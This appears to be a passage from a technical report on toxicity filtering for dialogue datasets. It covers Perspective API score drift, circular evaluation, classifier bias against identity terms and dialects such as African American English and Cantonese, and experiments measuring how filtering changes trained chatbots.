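The labels behind the scores also don't quite match the public definition. That definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's instructions let raters apply the label for either reason.

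Researchers also disagree about what a score means. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes the scores as calibrated, so that 0.7 means a 70% chance that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus. Both descriptions can be right, because scores set on balanced data are too high for a corpus where abuse is rare, as with class weights. If 5% of a corpus were toxic and its texts were otherwise similar to Jigsaw's, a score of 0.7 would mean only about an 11% chance that a text is toxic.

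### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without publicly numbering each version or announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a test in which language models complete about 100,000 sentence openings. The test's makers had published Perspective scores for the openings in 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same openings again in February 2023.

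The number of openings scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for toxicity, fell by 49% according to the paper's text, but the counts in its table show a 46% fall, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, although their wording had not changed.

"Filtered with Perspective at 0.5" doesn't describe a reproducible step in building a training corpus, because the same rule would have removed about twice as many of these openings in 2020 as in 2023. The newer scores may be more accurate, since Jigsaw retrained the model partly to correct its mistakes, but checking this would require human labels.

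The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had published toxicity results for 37 language models and kept their old scores as it added new models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs, the benchmark was about six months old. Thirteen models had different values on the main measure, and 24 changed rank, including one OpenAI model that rose from 35th place to 23rd.

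Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date they were scored, and to rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. Maintainers of a running benchmark can also keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore them whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, every older result needs rescoring.

Rescoring text with Perspective will be impossible after 31 December 2026, when the service closes, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it won't help users move to another. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, recording the time of each query in place of a version number. Researchers will be able to compare new detectors with those scores, but they won't be able to get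 Perspective scores for new text.

### When the filter grades its own work

If developers filter data with a classifier and then grade the trained model with the same classifier, they can't see the classifier's mistakes in the result. Suppose a classifier catches crude insults but misses polite ones, and removing the crude ones from the training data makes the model produce a tenth as many. Developers who grade the model with that classifier will measure a 90% drop in insults, even if the model produces as many polite ones as before.

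| Share of the model's replies | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Crude insults | 4% | 0.4% |
| Polite insults | 2% | 2% |
| Abuse measured by the same classifier | 4% | 0.4% |
| Abuse measured by people | 6% | 2.4% |

The classifier measures a 90% improvement, while people measure 60%. False alarms also distort the result, because if the classifier wrongly flags a harmless way of speaking, filtering removes it from the corpus, the model uses it less, and the classifier's score counts the drop as an improvement. Perspective's errors of this kind on words for social groups are well documented. LCCC's comparison with STC has the same flaw, because the blocklists that cleaned the corpus were also used to score it.

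Hartmann and colleagues argue that this happened across the whole field. Researchers used Perspective's scores as labels for training other classifiers and text generators, then tested those systems on benchmarks that also relied on Perspective. A system that copied Perspective's mistakes would score well because the benchmarks contained the same mistakes.

Hartmann and colleagues' evidence shows that the problem could have occurred on a large scale, but not how much it distorted results. They assigned each paper to one main use, so the 29 filtering papers and the 61 grading papers don't overlap, and the counts can't show how many studies did both filtering and grading. They describe their case for the loop as qualitative.

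Welbl and colleagues removed web pages with high Perspective scores from a training corpus, then used Perspective to grade the resulting models. They chose it for filtering because it most closely matched the automatic test. For another method, which filtered the model's output, they used a separate BERT classifier so that the same tool would not do both the filtering and the grading.

They also had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. High scores had become rare, so they oversampled high-scoring continuations and weighted the results back, as in the audit above. The human ratings improved along with Perspective's scores, so the gains weren't just a product of circular grading. But after the strongest interventions, raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained, so reducing those scores further would have improved the test result more than the model.

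### Choosing a replacement

Auditing a filter with a different detector doesn't automatically make the audit independent. Detoxify was trained on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised, so it shares much of Perspective's definition of toxicity. If a developer filters with one and grades the result with the other, the two will still have some errors in common.

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a replacement. Five are technical:

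- Each version has a permanent name that researchers can cite.
- The makers state what the tool measures and where it stops being valid.
- It accepts the earlier conversation, the speaker and the target as input.
- Its score reflects how far people agree about a text.
- The makers publish separate results for each language.

The other five concern who controls the tool. It should be open-source, independent of any company and separate from whatever it evaluates, so that the same tool doesn't both label training data and grade the models trained on it. Outsiders should be able to inspect its weights, training data and labelling instructions. The groups most affected by abuse should help define toxicity. Independent auditors should publish what they find, and several institutions should share the cost.

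Some of these aims conflict. A tool that takes into account who is speaking to whom needs more personal data, often about people who are already targets of abuse. Publishing details about the raters creates a similar privacy risk for them.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no existing classifier has both a fixed version and a clearly stated scope. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name that developers call. Llama Guard and similar open models have downloadable weights and accept a written policy, which gives developers more control over the definition of toxic content. But a small edit to the policy can change the results, so developers need to save its exact wording with the model version.

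Developers can filter a dialogue corpus with a classifier trained on their own labels and have people audit the kept and removed pairs. People should also grade a sample of the trained dialogue model's replies, including replies to hostile users. If the developers also want an automatic score, they can use a model that had no part in the filtering or labelling, and check its scores against the human grades before relying on them.

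## Whose speech is wrongly removed and what abuse gets through

A single error rate for a whole corpus can hide large differences between groups of speakers. If a filter wrongly deletes 1% of most people's harmless messages but 20% of those from a group that wrote 5% of the corpus, the overall rate is still only about 2%. Many of these errors come from the training labels, and developers can measure and partly correct them.

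### Harmless sentences that name a group

Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, so a classifier could lower its loss by treating the word as evidence of abuse.

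Researchers measured the effect by writing templates such as "I hate all [group]" and "[group] people are just like everyone else" and filling them with dozens of identity terms. Only the term changes within a template, so it must cause any differences in the scores.

They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. For each badly affected term, they added enough to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the average for texts of similar length. They measured bias by summing the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. This inexpensive fix reduced the sum by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, but most of the bias remained. Adding the same number of random passages left the sum at 77.72, so the improvement didn't come from extra data alone. The classifier still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before.

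Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, found similar faults in other classifiers. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test sentences. The table shows how often each classifier flagged the harmless ones.

| Harmless sentences | First BERT classifier | Second BERT classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements that name a group | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% |
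| Negated hate ("No immigrant deserves to die") | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% |
| Swearing at nobody | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Perspective and the two BERT classifiers all handled ordinary swearing well. Perspective wrongly flagged far fewer neutral statements about groups than the BERT classifiers did, but it flagged 46% of positive ones, such as "I love immigrants". A fourth system, the commercial SiftNinja, flagged none of the neutral or positive statements, but it caught only 7.9% of the plainest expressions of hatred, so its low rate of wrongful flags doesn't show that it is a good filter.

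### African American English

Many African Americans speak African American English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. Some of its friendly expressions use words that other speakers consider rude. In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though both are harmless.

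Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled without knowing anything about who wrote them. A word-based detector estimated each tweet's dialect.

| Tweets wrongly flagged | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection, as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection, as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

On the first collection, overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for White-aligned English (87.5%). Crowdworkers had labeled so many of the African American English tweets offensive that a classifier could match most of those labels by flagging nearly every tweet. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African American English.

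The 46.3% is probably too low, because it counts only tweets that the crowdworkers hadn't called offensive. If they misjudged a friendly tweet and the classifier repeated their mistake, the test counted the result as correct. The bias also appeared when the researchers used authors' self-reported race instead of the dialect detector. The first classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to call tweets by African American authors offensive as tweets by White authors.

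Word lists cause similar losses. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports that the blocklist used for C4 removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures rely on the same dialect detector, which was built for tweets and is much less reliable on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers check documents that the detector had labelled African American English. They found no features of the dialect in 55% of the documents that scored 0.5 to 0.6, and in 77% of those that scored above 0.9. Many were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so the 42% partly reflects the removal of pages that are not speech.

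Even so, Deas and colleagues found other evidence of bias. They ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 gave lower average scores to African American English than to White Mainstream English. Within African American English, 11 of the 16 were more likely to keep transcripts of natural speech than tweets or song lyrics. This helps a corpus of recorded conversations, but most dialogue corpora come from social media.

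C4's blocklist also missed a lot of unsuitable text. The native speakers judged 28.9% of the remaining texts with dialect features inappropriate for a language model to produce. Some contained blocklisted words with altered spellings.

### Reclaimed slurs and queer slang

People sometimes use a slur for their own group in a friendly or proud way. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) explains that classifiers trained mainly on outsiders' use of such words can learn to treat every use as hostile. Judging a use correctly often requires knowing who wrote it, and a dialogue pair rarely includes that information.

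Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether classifiers can use the clues that do exist. They made 109 templates from non-binary users' tweets, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker", and inserted different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators shared the work of judging whether each text would be harmful if a member of the group had written it, and if an outsider had.

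All five language models did worst on texts with clear signs that the author belonged to the group, with an F1 for detecting harm of at most 0.24. Such texts are rarely harmful, so false alarms probably account for much of the low score. Asking the larger models to reason step by step about the author's identity helped only a little.

These results don't give an error rate for ordinary conversation, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had already rated highly toxic. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang whose examples are all harmless, is a broader test. The classifier used to filter Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, flagged 7.81% of the examples, and a version of HateBERT trained to detect implicit hate flagged 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, along with some other slang terms.

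### Replies that oppose abuse

Replies that object to abuse often quote it. Röttger and colleagues interviewed one person who had seen moderation systems flag such replies, in which "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out". Perspective flagged most of the HateCheck replies that quoted hate to object to it, and 81.6% of those that objected without a direct quotation, such as "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting."

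The problem may be smaller in real conversations. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) scored the toxicity of real replies that opposed hate, then removed the quotations, replaced slurs with "person" and scored the replies again. The average score hardly changed. Quoted hate was apparently too rare to explain the high scores, so much of the toxicity probably came from the repliers' own words. If a policy keeps civil objections and removes abusive ones, a filter is right to delete some of these replies.

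An average can still hide individual mistakes, and civil objections to abuse are scarce enough to be worth recovering. Developers can have a person or a language model check flagged replies to abusive messages before deleting them. There are far fewer of these replies than there are removals overall.

### Two audits of web filters

Two recent audits by overlapping teams tested filters on English web pages. Both studied sentences that mention people from different groups rather than text those people wrote, so they can't measure bias against dialects.

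Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 pages each and classified the people named in them by gender and origin. They counted ethnic minorities in Western countries as "post-colonial". The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
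| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a small open classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Women lost more mentions than men under both lists and two of the three classifiers. The gap was negligible under the third classifier, Perspective. Even the Shutterstock list, which removed the most, lowered women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. Part of the gap comes from sexual content that developers may have wanted to delete. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, although it wasn't among the five most common before filtering.

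The researchers also tested two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit. These removed between 11% and 45% of mentions and affected men more than women. But they kept most of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful, so they can't replace an abuse filter.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four training-data filters: the two word lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a BERT model retrained on posts from banned Reddit forums. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

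| Sentences that mention | Shutterstock list | Hatebase list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% |

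Transgender people, women and Central Americans fared worst under the Shutterstock list and the guardrails. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Among the flagged sentences that mention transgender people, the Shutterstock list matched three quarters. Comparing how much each group lost overall would also require counting the sentences about each group that no filter flagged.

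The sexual word list causes most of the flags. The near-total flag rate for Central Americans may come from a few kinds of repeated text, such as sexual advertisements, but the paper doesn't break that rate down by type of text.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a medical explanation of scraping skin from a wart. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% isn't a general error rate. Two readers also can't represent how different communities would judge the text.

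### Cantonese treated as noise in LCCC

LCCC's first blocklist covers "dirty words, sensitive words, and dialect", so Wang and colleagues deleted some conversations because of the variety of Chinese they used. Speakers of Mandarin, the standard language, often can't understand spoken Cantonese, and written Cantonese has its own words and particles.

Two of the paper's thirteen examples of noise appear to be Cantonese. One, the taunt about having no friends that illustrates the rule against names, ends in the Cantonese particles 架啦. In the other, someone says they couldn't sleep, and the reply is roughly "A nightmare jolted me awake, the zombie dream I'm most afraid of!" The reply uses the Cantonese 发恶梦 for having a nightmare instead of the Mandarin 做噩梦. The paper labels it "not fluent", but apart from what looks like a typing error it is a natural, relevant answer.

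This second example suggests that the word list wasn't the only stage that removed Cantonese. LCCC's annotators could mark a conversation as noisy because it lacked fluency. If they often marked Cantonese this way, the classifier would have learned to delete it even when it contained no listed word.

The remaining conversations would contain few Cantonese particles, verbs or idioms, so a model trained on them would be more likely to misunderstand Cantonese speakers and to answer them in Mandarin. The model would also be poorly prepared for hostile Cantonese speakers, because the conversations would contain few Cantonese insults and few civil replies to them. The paper doesn't count the conversations deleted for dialect, so the size of the loss is unknown.

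A team building a Mandarin chatbot can reasonably leave out Cantonese, but it should use a separate language filter and report how much that filter removed. The Cantonese conversations could then form their own corpus, with an abuse filter trained on Cantonese labels.

### Abuse that filters miss

HateCheck also has hateful sentences of several kinds, and its results show that recall drops when the hostility is less direct.

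| Hateful sentences | First BERT classifier | Second BERT classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("[group] are scum") | 91.4% | 80.7% | 98.6% |
| Implicit ("[group] belong in a zoo") | 71.4% | 61.4% | 85.0% |
| Expressed with a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% |

The first BERT classifier caught 71.4% of implicit hate, but it also flagged 79.4% of neutral statements about the same groups, so its flags probably depended more on the group's name than on the insult. Perspective caught 85.0% of implicit hate and flagged only 15.9% of the neutral statements, which is better evidence that it could recognise implicit hate. Developers should always check recall on implicit hate alongside the flag rate for harmless sentences about the same groups.

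These results may also be too optimistic for dialogue. The implicit sentences in HateCheck all name a group, which a classifier can use as a cue. An insult aimed at one person, such as "My dog could build a straighter one", may contain no such cue.

Coded terms are hard to filter because their meaning depends on knowledge outside the text. Suppose members of a hostile forum start calling immigrants "suitcases". A classifier trained on last year's labels will treat "Too many suitcases at the station today" as a remark about luggage. Hartmann and colleagues note that changes in slurs and coded language gave Jigsaw a good reason to keep retraining Perspective. Developers can look for such terms by regularly reading the messages their filter keeps from hostile forums. They also need new labels, because adding "suitcases" to a word list would delete ordinary travel advice.

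People also disagree about whether sarcasm is abusive. "Congratulations on the shelf, the landfill will love it" could be an insult or a joke between friends. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because whether it is hateful depends heavily on the reader's values. A recall figure for sarcasm would therefore depend partly on who labelled the data. Detectors can also do badly on subtle categories like this. For political incivility, Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold.

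Abuse can also build up over several messages. Someone asks, "Which car is yours?", the other person answers, "The blue one," and the first replies, "Tyres are expensive, aren't they?" These messages are threatening only when read together. A classifier given only the last two could miss the threat, and HateCheck doesn't test for this because each of its cases is a single text. One way to check for missed abuse is to have a language model read a sample of whole conversations that the filter kept, especially those between users who have argued before.

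A filter's overall recall can be high even when it misses most of the abuse in a less common language. Suppose 90% of a corpus is English and 10% is Bengali, with equal rates of abuse. If the filter finds 80% of English abuse but only 30% of Bengali abuse, overall recall is still 75%, yet Bengali accounts for 28% of the abuse that remains. Even in Chinese, which has far more labelled data than most languages, two of the detectors that Deng and colleagues tested had recall of 22% and 72%. Each language therefore needs its own audit sample, however small its share of the corpus.

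Using more filters doesn't guarantee that they catch everything either. In the 2026 audit, all four training-data filters passed 2,948 sentences that one guardrail, MD-Judge, classified as toxic or harmful to a group's image. These were about 1.1% of the sentences no filter had flagged. The number that are actually harmful could be much lower, since the two students would have kept 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged.

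### What the remedies achieve

Swapping identity terms is the easiest test to run. Developers take harmless and abusive replies from their own corpus, change only the group named, and compare the scores. If "My wife is a Muslim teacher" scores 0.6 and the same sentence with "Christian" scores 0.1, the classifier is treating the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity. Template sentences written for such tests are short and artificial, so Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, built a test set of real comments labelled for the identities they mention. Swapping one word can't reveal bias against a dialect, which has to be tested with real, harmless messages by its speakers.

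Retraining with harmless examples removes some of the bias these tests find, as the 29% reduction on Wikipedia comments shows. For a dialogue filter, the examples should come from conversation instead of encyclopedia articles and include friendly uses of the words that cause the most false alarms.

Better instructions can also improve the labels. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions. With no information about dialect, the workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. That fell to 33.1% when the researchers told them the dialect, and to 30.1% when they also had to think about the author's likely race. The improvement is substantial, but the researchers didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the study doesn't show how much those labels would reduce wrongful removals. Some raters may also have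 changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Raters from the affected group know better how its members use language, and labels from such raters improved a classifier in the ModelCitizens study described earlier. But they don't always agree with each other, so one member can't settle what the group considers abusive. The three native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text (κ = 0.62). They hardly agreed on whether the text was appropriate for a language model to produce (κ = 0.19), and their agreement on whether it reinforced a stereotype was no better than chance (κ = −0.02).

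Developers could also set a higher threshold for dialects whose harmless messages score too high. This can equalise false-positive rates, but it can't fix a classifier that ranks messages wrongly. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, and a threshold high enough to keep it would also let through many real insults. Developers would also need to identify the dialect, which Deas and colleagues' checks show can be unreliable outside Twitter. None of these studies tested separate thresholds, so retraining on better labels is the safer first choice. Separate thresholds make more sense for languages, which are easier to identify and often need different classifiers anyway.

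### When a stricter filter is still reasonable

Developers of a chatbot for children may accept many wrongful removals to avoid one abusive reply. Publishers of a public dataset may do the same, because they can't control who trains on it or recall every copy. Missed abuse matters much more than wrongful removals in these projects, which justifies a lower threshold for removal.

There is also a good reason to filter reclaimed slurs strictly. Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged the same words differently depending on who wrote them. A chatbot doesn't belong to the group that reclaimed a slur, so a word that is friendly between two queer friends may sound like an insult from it. Similarly, Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in White Mainstream English, although these users still need chatbots to understand African American English.

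Like friendly insults, this is a reason to filter replies more strictly than contexts. A user's message that is written in African American English or uses a reclaimed slur can stay as context for a suitable reply.

If a classifier gives inflated scores to one group's harmless messages, lowering the threshold can remove far more of that group's text than of others'. Developers should therefore correct the known biases before lowering the threshold, then measure wrongful removals for each group again. For example, a chatbot for children doesn't need slurs, but it should be able to answer a child who says, "I have two mums."

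## What filtering does to the model trained on the data

Developers can use an audit to estimate how much abuse a filter left in a corpus, but not to predict how a chatbot trained on that corpus will behave. For that, they have to train one model on the filtered data and another on the original, then compare their replies. Few teams have done this with dialogue, because each model needs its own pretraining run. Even the comparison between LCCC and STC used two different corpora rather than filtered and unfiltered versions of the same one.

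### Deleting messages or deleting authors

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on conversations. They trained three chatbots from scratch, using only 400 million parameters each because repeating the runs with their main 2.7-billion-parameter model would have needed too much computing. They trained one on all the Reddit data and the other two on the filtered versions described earlier, one without flagged pairs (70% of the data) and one without frequently flagged authors (30%).

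The researchers then had each chatbot reply to Reddit threads and checked the replies with a word list and a classifier. To see whether filtering had harmed the chatbots' conversation, they measured perplexity on ConvAI2, the corpus that crowdworkers wrote politely. Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts what people actually wrote. For a reply of *n* tokens with loss L, as defined at the start of the report, it is

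perplexity = exp(L / *n*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 17 would have a perplexity of 17, so lower perplexity is better. The researchers also scored each of the model's replies on how many words it shared with the human reply.

| Pretraining data | Replies with a listed word | Replies flagged by the classifier | Perplexity | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4.3% | 15.9% | 17.3 | 0.153 |
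| Without flagged authors | 1.8% | 11.1% | 17.2 | 0.157 |
| Without flagged pairs | 1.1% | 5.8% | 17.2 | 0.154 |

Deleting flagged pairs cut flagged replies by almost two thirds. Deleting authors removed more than twice as much text but cut flagged replies by less than a third.

Some of this improvement may be circular. Xu and colleagues trained their classifiers on much the same labelled messages as the one that graded the replies, so they probably miss some of the same toxic language. But words on the word list also became rarer, even though the list was not used in this filtering.

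Perplexity on ConvAI2 hardly changed, even when filtering removed 70% of the text. There was so much Reddit text that a small model still had plenty to learn from, which wouldn't be true of a small corpus. Nobody in ConvAI2 is hostile, so perplexity on it doesn't measure whether a chatbot has become worse at dealing with hostile people.

### After fine-tuning on polite conversations

After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned both filtered chatbots on the crowdworkers' conversations, the classifier flagged 6.8% of replies from the chatbot trained without flagged pairs and 6.4% from the one trained without flagged authors. That is a difference of about eight replies across 2,000 threads, so deleting pairs no longer had an advantage.

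The published results don't include an unfiltered 400-million-parameter chatbot after fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the benefit of filtering remained. Fine-tuning on the same kind of conversations lowered the larger, unfiltered model's rate from 19.3% to 10.0%. If the small unfiltered chatbot had improved in proportion, its rate would have fallen to about 8.2%, and filtering would have reduced the finished chatbot's rate by only about a fifth. This estimate is crude, since models of different sizes may respond differently to fine-tuning.

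Fine-tuning on polite dialogue did not improve the larger model's replies when people tried to provoke it. In the 180 adversarial conversations, judges accepted 57.2% of its replies before fine-tuning and 55.0% afterwards. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers have to filter the pretraining data, because a model retains abusive language from that data and can reproduce it.

That is plausible, but they didn't run the adversarial test on the filtered chatbots. Filtering made a chatbot less offensive in ordinary Reddit threads, but we don't know whether it also made the chatbot harder to provoke.

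### Word lists and classifiers on web text

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared the two stages of a typical filter by training language models on a billion tokens of web pages. They removed examples with banned words from one version of the data, and examples that the classifier Detoxify scored above 0.25 from another. They replaced the removed text with clean text so that every model trained on the same amount of data.

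They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of sentence openings described earlier, by having each model continue every opening 25 times. The table shows the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation from the model with a billion parameters. Detoxify scored the continuations for the first two columns of results. A different classifier, trained to recognise implicit toxicity such as stereotypes, scored them for the last column.

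| Training data | All openings | Toxic openings only | All openings, implicit toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 59.1% | 84.8% | 56.3% |
| Filtered with the word list | 44.8% | 63.7% | 45.5% |
| Filtered with Detoxify | 35.7% | 51.3% | 41.0% |

Both filters worked, and the classifier, Detoxify, worked better than the word list. Its lead was 9.1 percentage points when Detoxify also graded the results, but 4.5 points with a different grader. The two graders measure different things, so using Detoxify for both filtering and grading may explain only part of that change. The researchers deliberately used it for both to give the filter its best chance of success.

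Filtering also compared well with training a finished model to be less toxic. Coalson and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to the unfiltered model. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that people rated higher. The resulting model's toxicity rates were 43.3% by Detoxify's standard and 40.6% for implicit toxicity, so DPO did worse than the Detoxify filter on one measure and about the same on the other.

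Perplexity on harmless web text improved slightly with either filter, from 18.7 to 18.5 or 18.6. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a story passage fell from 50.9% to 49.8% with the word list and 49.1% with the classifier. Both drops are small, but the researchers could replace everything they removed, which a team cleaning the only chat logs it has can't do.

The ranking of the two filters probably carries over to dialogue, where many insults contain no word on the filter's list. The percentages don't carry over, because they come from a model that continues sentences rather than replying to someone.

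### Answering abuse the model has never read

Xu and colleagues warn that if filtering removes all insults and good answers to them from the training data, the chatbot might copy or agree with whatever a hostile user types.

Coalson and colleagues' results partly support this. The model trained on Detoxify-filtered text produced toxic continuations for 51.3% of toxic openings and 20.1% of harmless ones, because the toxic openings supplied hostility that the training data lacked. But the unfiltered model did so much more often after the same toxic openings, so in this test, seeing less toxic text in training did not make a model respond worse to it.

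The objection is strongest against filters that delete a pair when its context is abusive, as Xu and colleagues' did, because they also delete civil replies such as Mara's. Judging pairs by their replies keeps those examples, but the filter still has to check whether a reply agrees with the abuse. Such agreement seemed to become more common when Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT on safe replies.

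### Replacing the reply with a change of subject

Developers can keep the context of an abusive pair and write a new reply instead of deleting the pair. In half of the flagged pairs, Xu and colleagues replaced the reply with "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and the name of a random topic, such as paddleboarding, from a list of 1,087. They discarded the other half so that this one answer wouldn't make up too much of the chatbot's training data. Even so, if the classifier flagged 30% of pairs, about 18% of the remaining replies were changes of subject.

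The classifier flagged only 0.05% of the pretrained chatbot's replies to Reddit threads. But the chatbot changed the subject even during friendly conversations, and its word overlap with human replies on ConvAI2 fell from 0.153 to 0.072.

Pretraining again would have taken too long, so the researchers tried to correct this by fine-tuning the model on ordinary conversations mixed with different amounts of the change-of-subject data.

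| Fine-tuning data | Replies flagged on Reddit | Word overlap on ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.072 |
| Ordinary conversations | 13.2% | 0.187 |
| With changes of subject, weight 1 | 6.1% | 0.187 |
| With changes of subject, weight 3 | 0.2% | 0.186 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations alone undid most of the safety gain and left the chatbot about twice as offensive as the two chatbots trained on filtered data. It retained what it had learned about handling abuse only when the fine-tuning data included examples of it. Developers who use pretraining to teach a chatbot how to handle abuse should therefore expect to teach it again during fine-tuning.

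The larger chatbot showed the same trade-off. With a low weight on changes of subject, it changed the subject in 0.2% of Reddit threads, and the classifier flagged 7.5% of its replies. With the highest weight, it changed the subject in 66.1% of threads, and the classifier flagged 0.9% of its replies. Because 66.1% is more than double the share of Reddit pairs that the researchers' filter had flagged, this chatbot must have avoided many harmless discussions.

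The chatbot rarely changed the subject on ConvAI2 (0.2% of replies), and people found it about as engaging as the original in live friendly chats. A version trained with subject changes from the start of pretraining changed the subject more often, in 97.2% of Reddit threads and 0.4% of ConvAI2 conversations. The chatbots may have learned to recognise Reddit's style more than abuse.

The human-judged adversarial test is consistent with that explanation. Judges accepted 55.0% of replies from the original chatbot, 75.6% from the fine-tuned version, and only 68.3% from the version that avoided nearly every Reddit thread. The testers asked provocative questions in an ordinary conversational style, which may not have looked enough like Reddit. Keeping the original chatbot unchanged and blocking its bad replies with a separate classifier raised the share to 87.2%, or 94.4% when the classifier had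 been trained on adversarial conversations.

Changing the subject to a random topic is also a cruel response to some messages that a classifier might flag, such as one from a user who says their boss called them a useless cow.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a language model to turn harmful web pages into dialogues. In these, one speaker asks for something harmful and the other gives a reply that fits the request, declining, explaining why and, where it makes sense, offering an alternative. They also filtered 600 billion tokens of web text, rewrote harmful pages as educational material, and marked unsafe passages with a tag that the trained model then avoided producing. Together these measures reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%.

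Standard benchmark scores didn't fall, although the model refused some harmless requests. The main result doesn't show what filtering contributed, because the model also received all the other treatments. Most of the dialogues also teach a model to refuse requests. An insult like "Nobody asked you, idiot" contains no request to refuse, so developers would need to write or generate different replies, closer to Mara's.

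### Recognising abuse and producing it

Training a model on less abuse may also make it worse at identifying abuse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of web text. They removed documents that Perspective scored above thresholds between 0.3 and 0.95. For comparison, they also tried removing the least toxic documents instead.

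They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hate speech and on 30 sets of questions and answers. Removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions. Removing the least toxic documents helped on some tasks. Since every model was fine-tuned the same way, the differences must come from pretraining.

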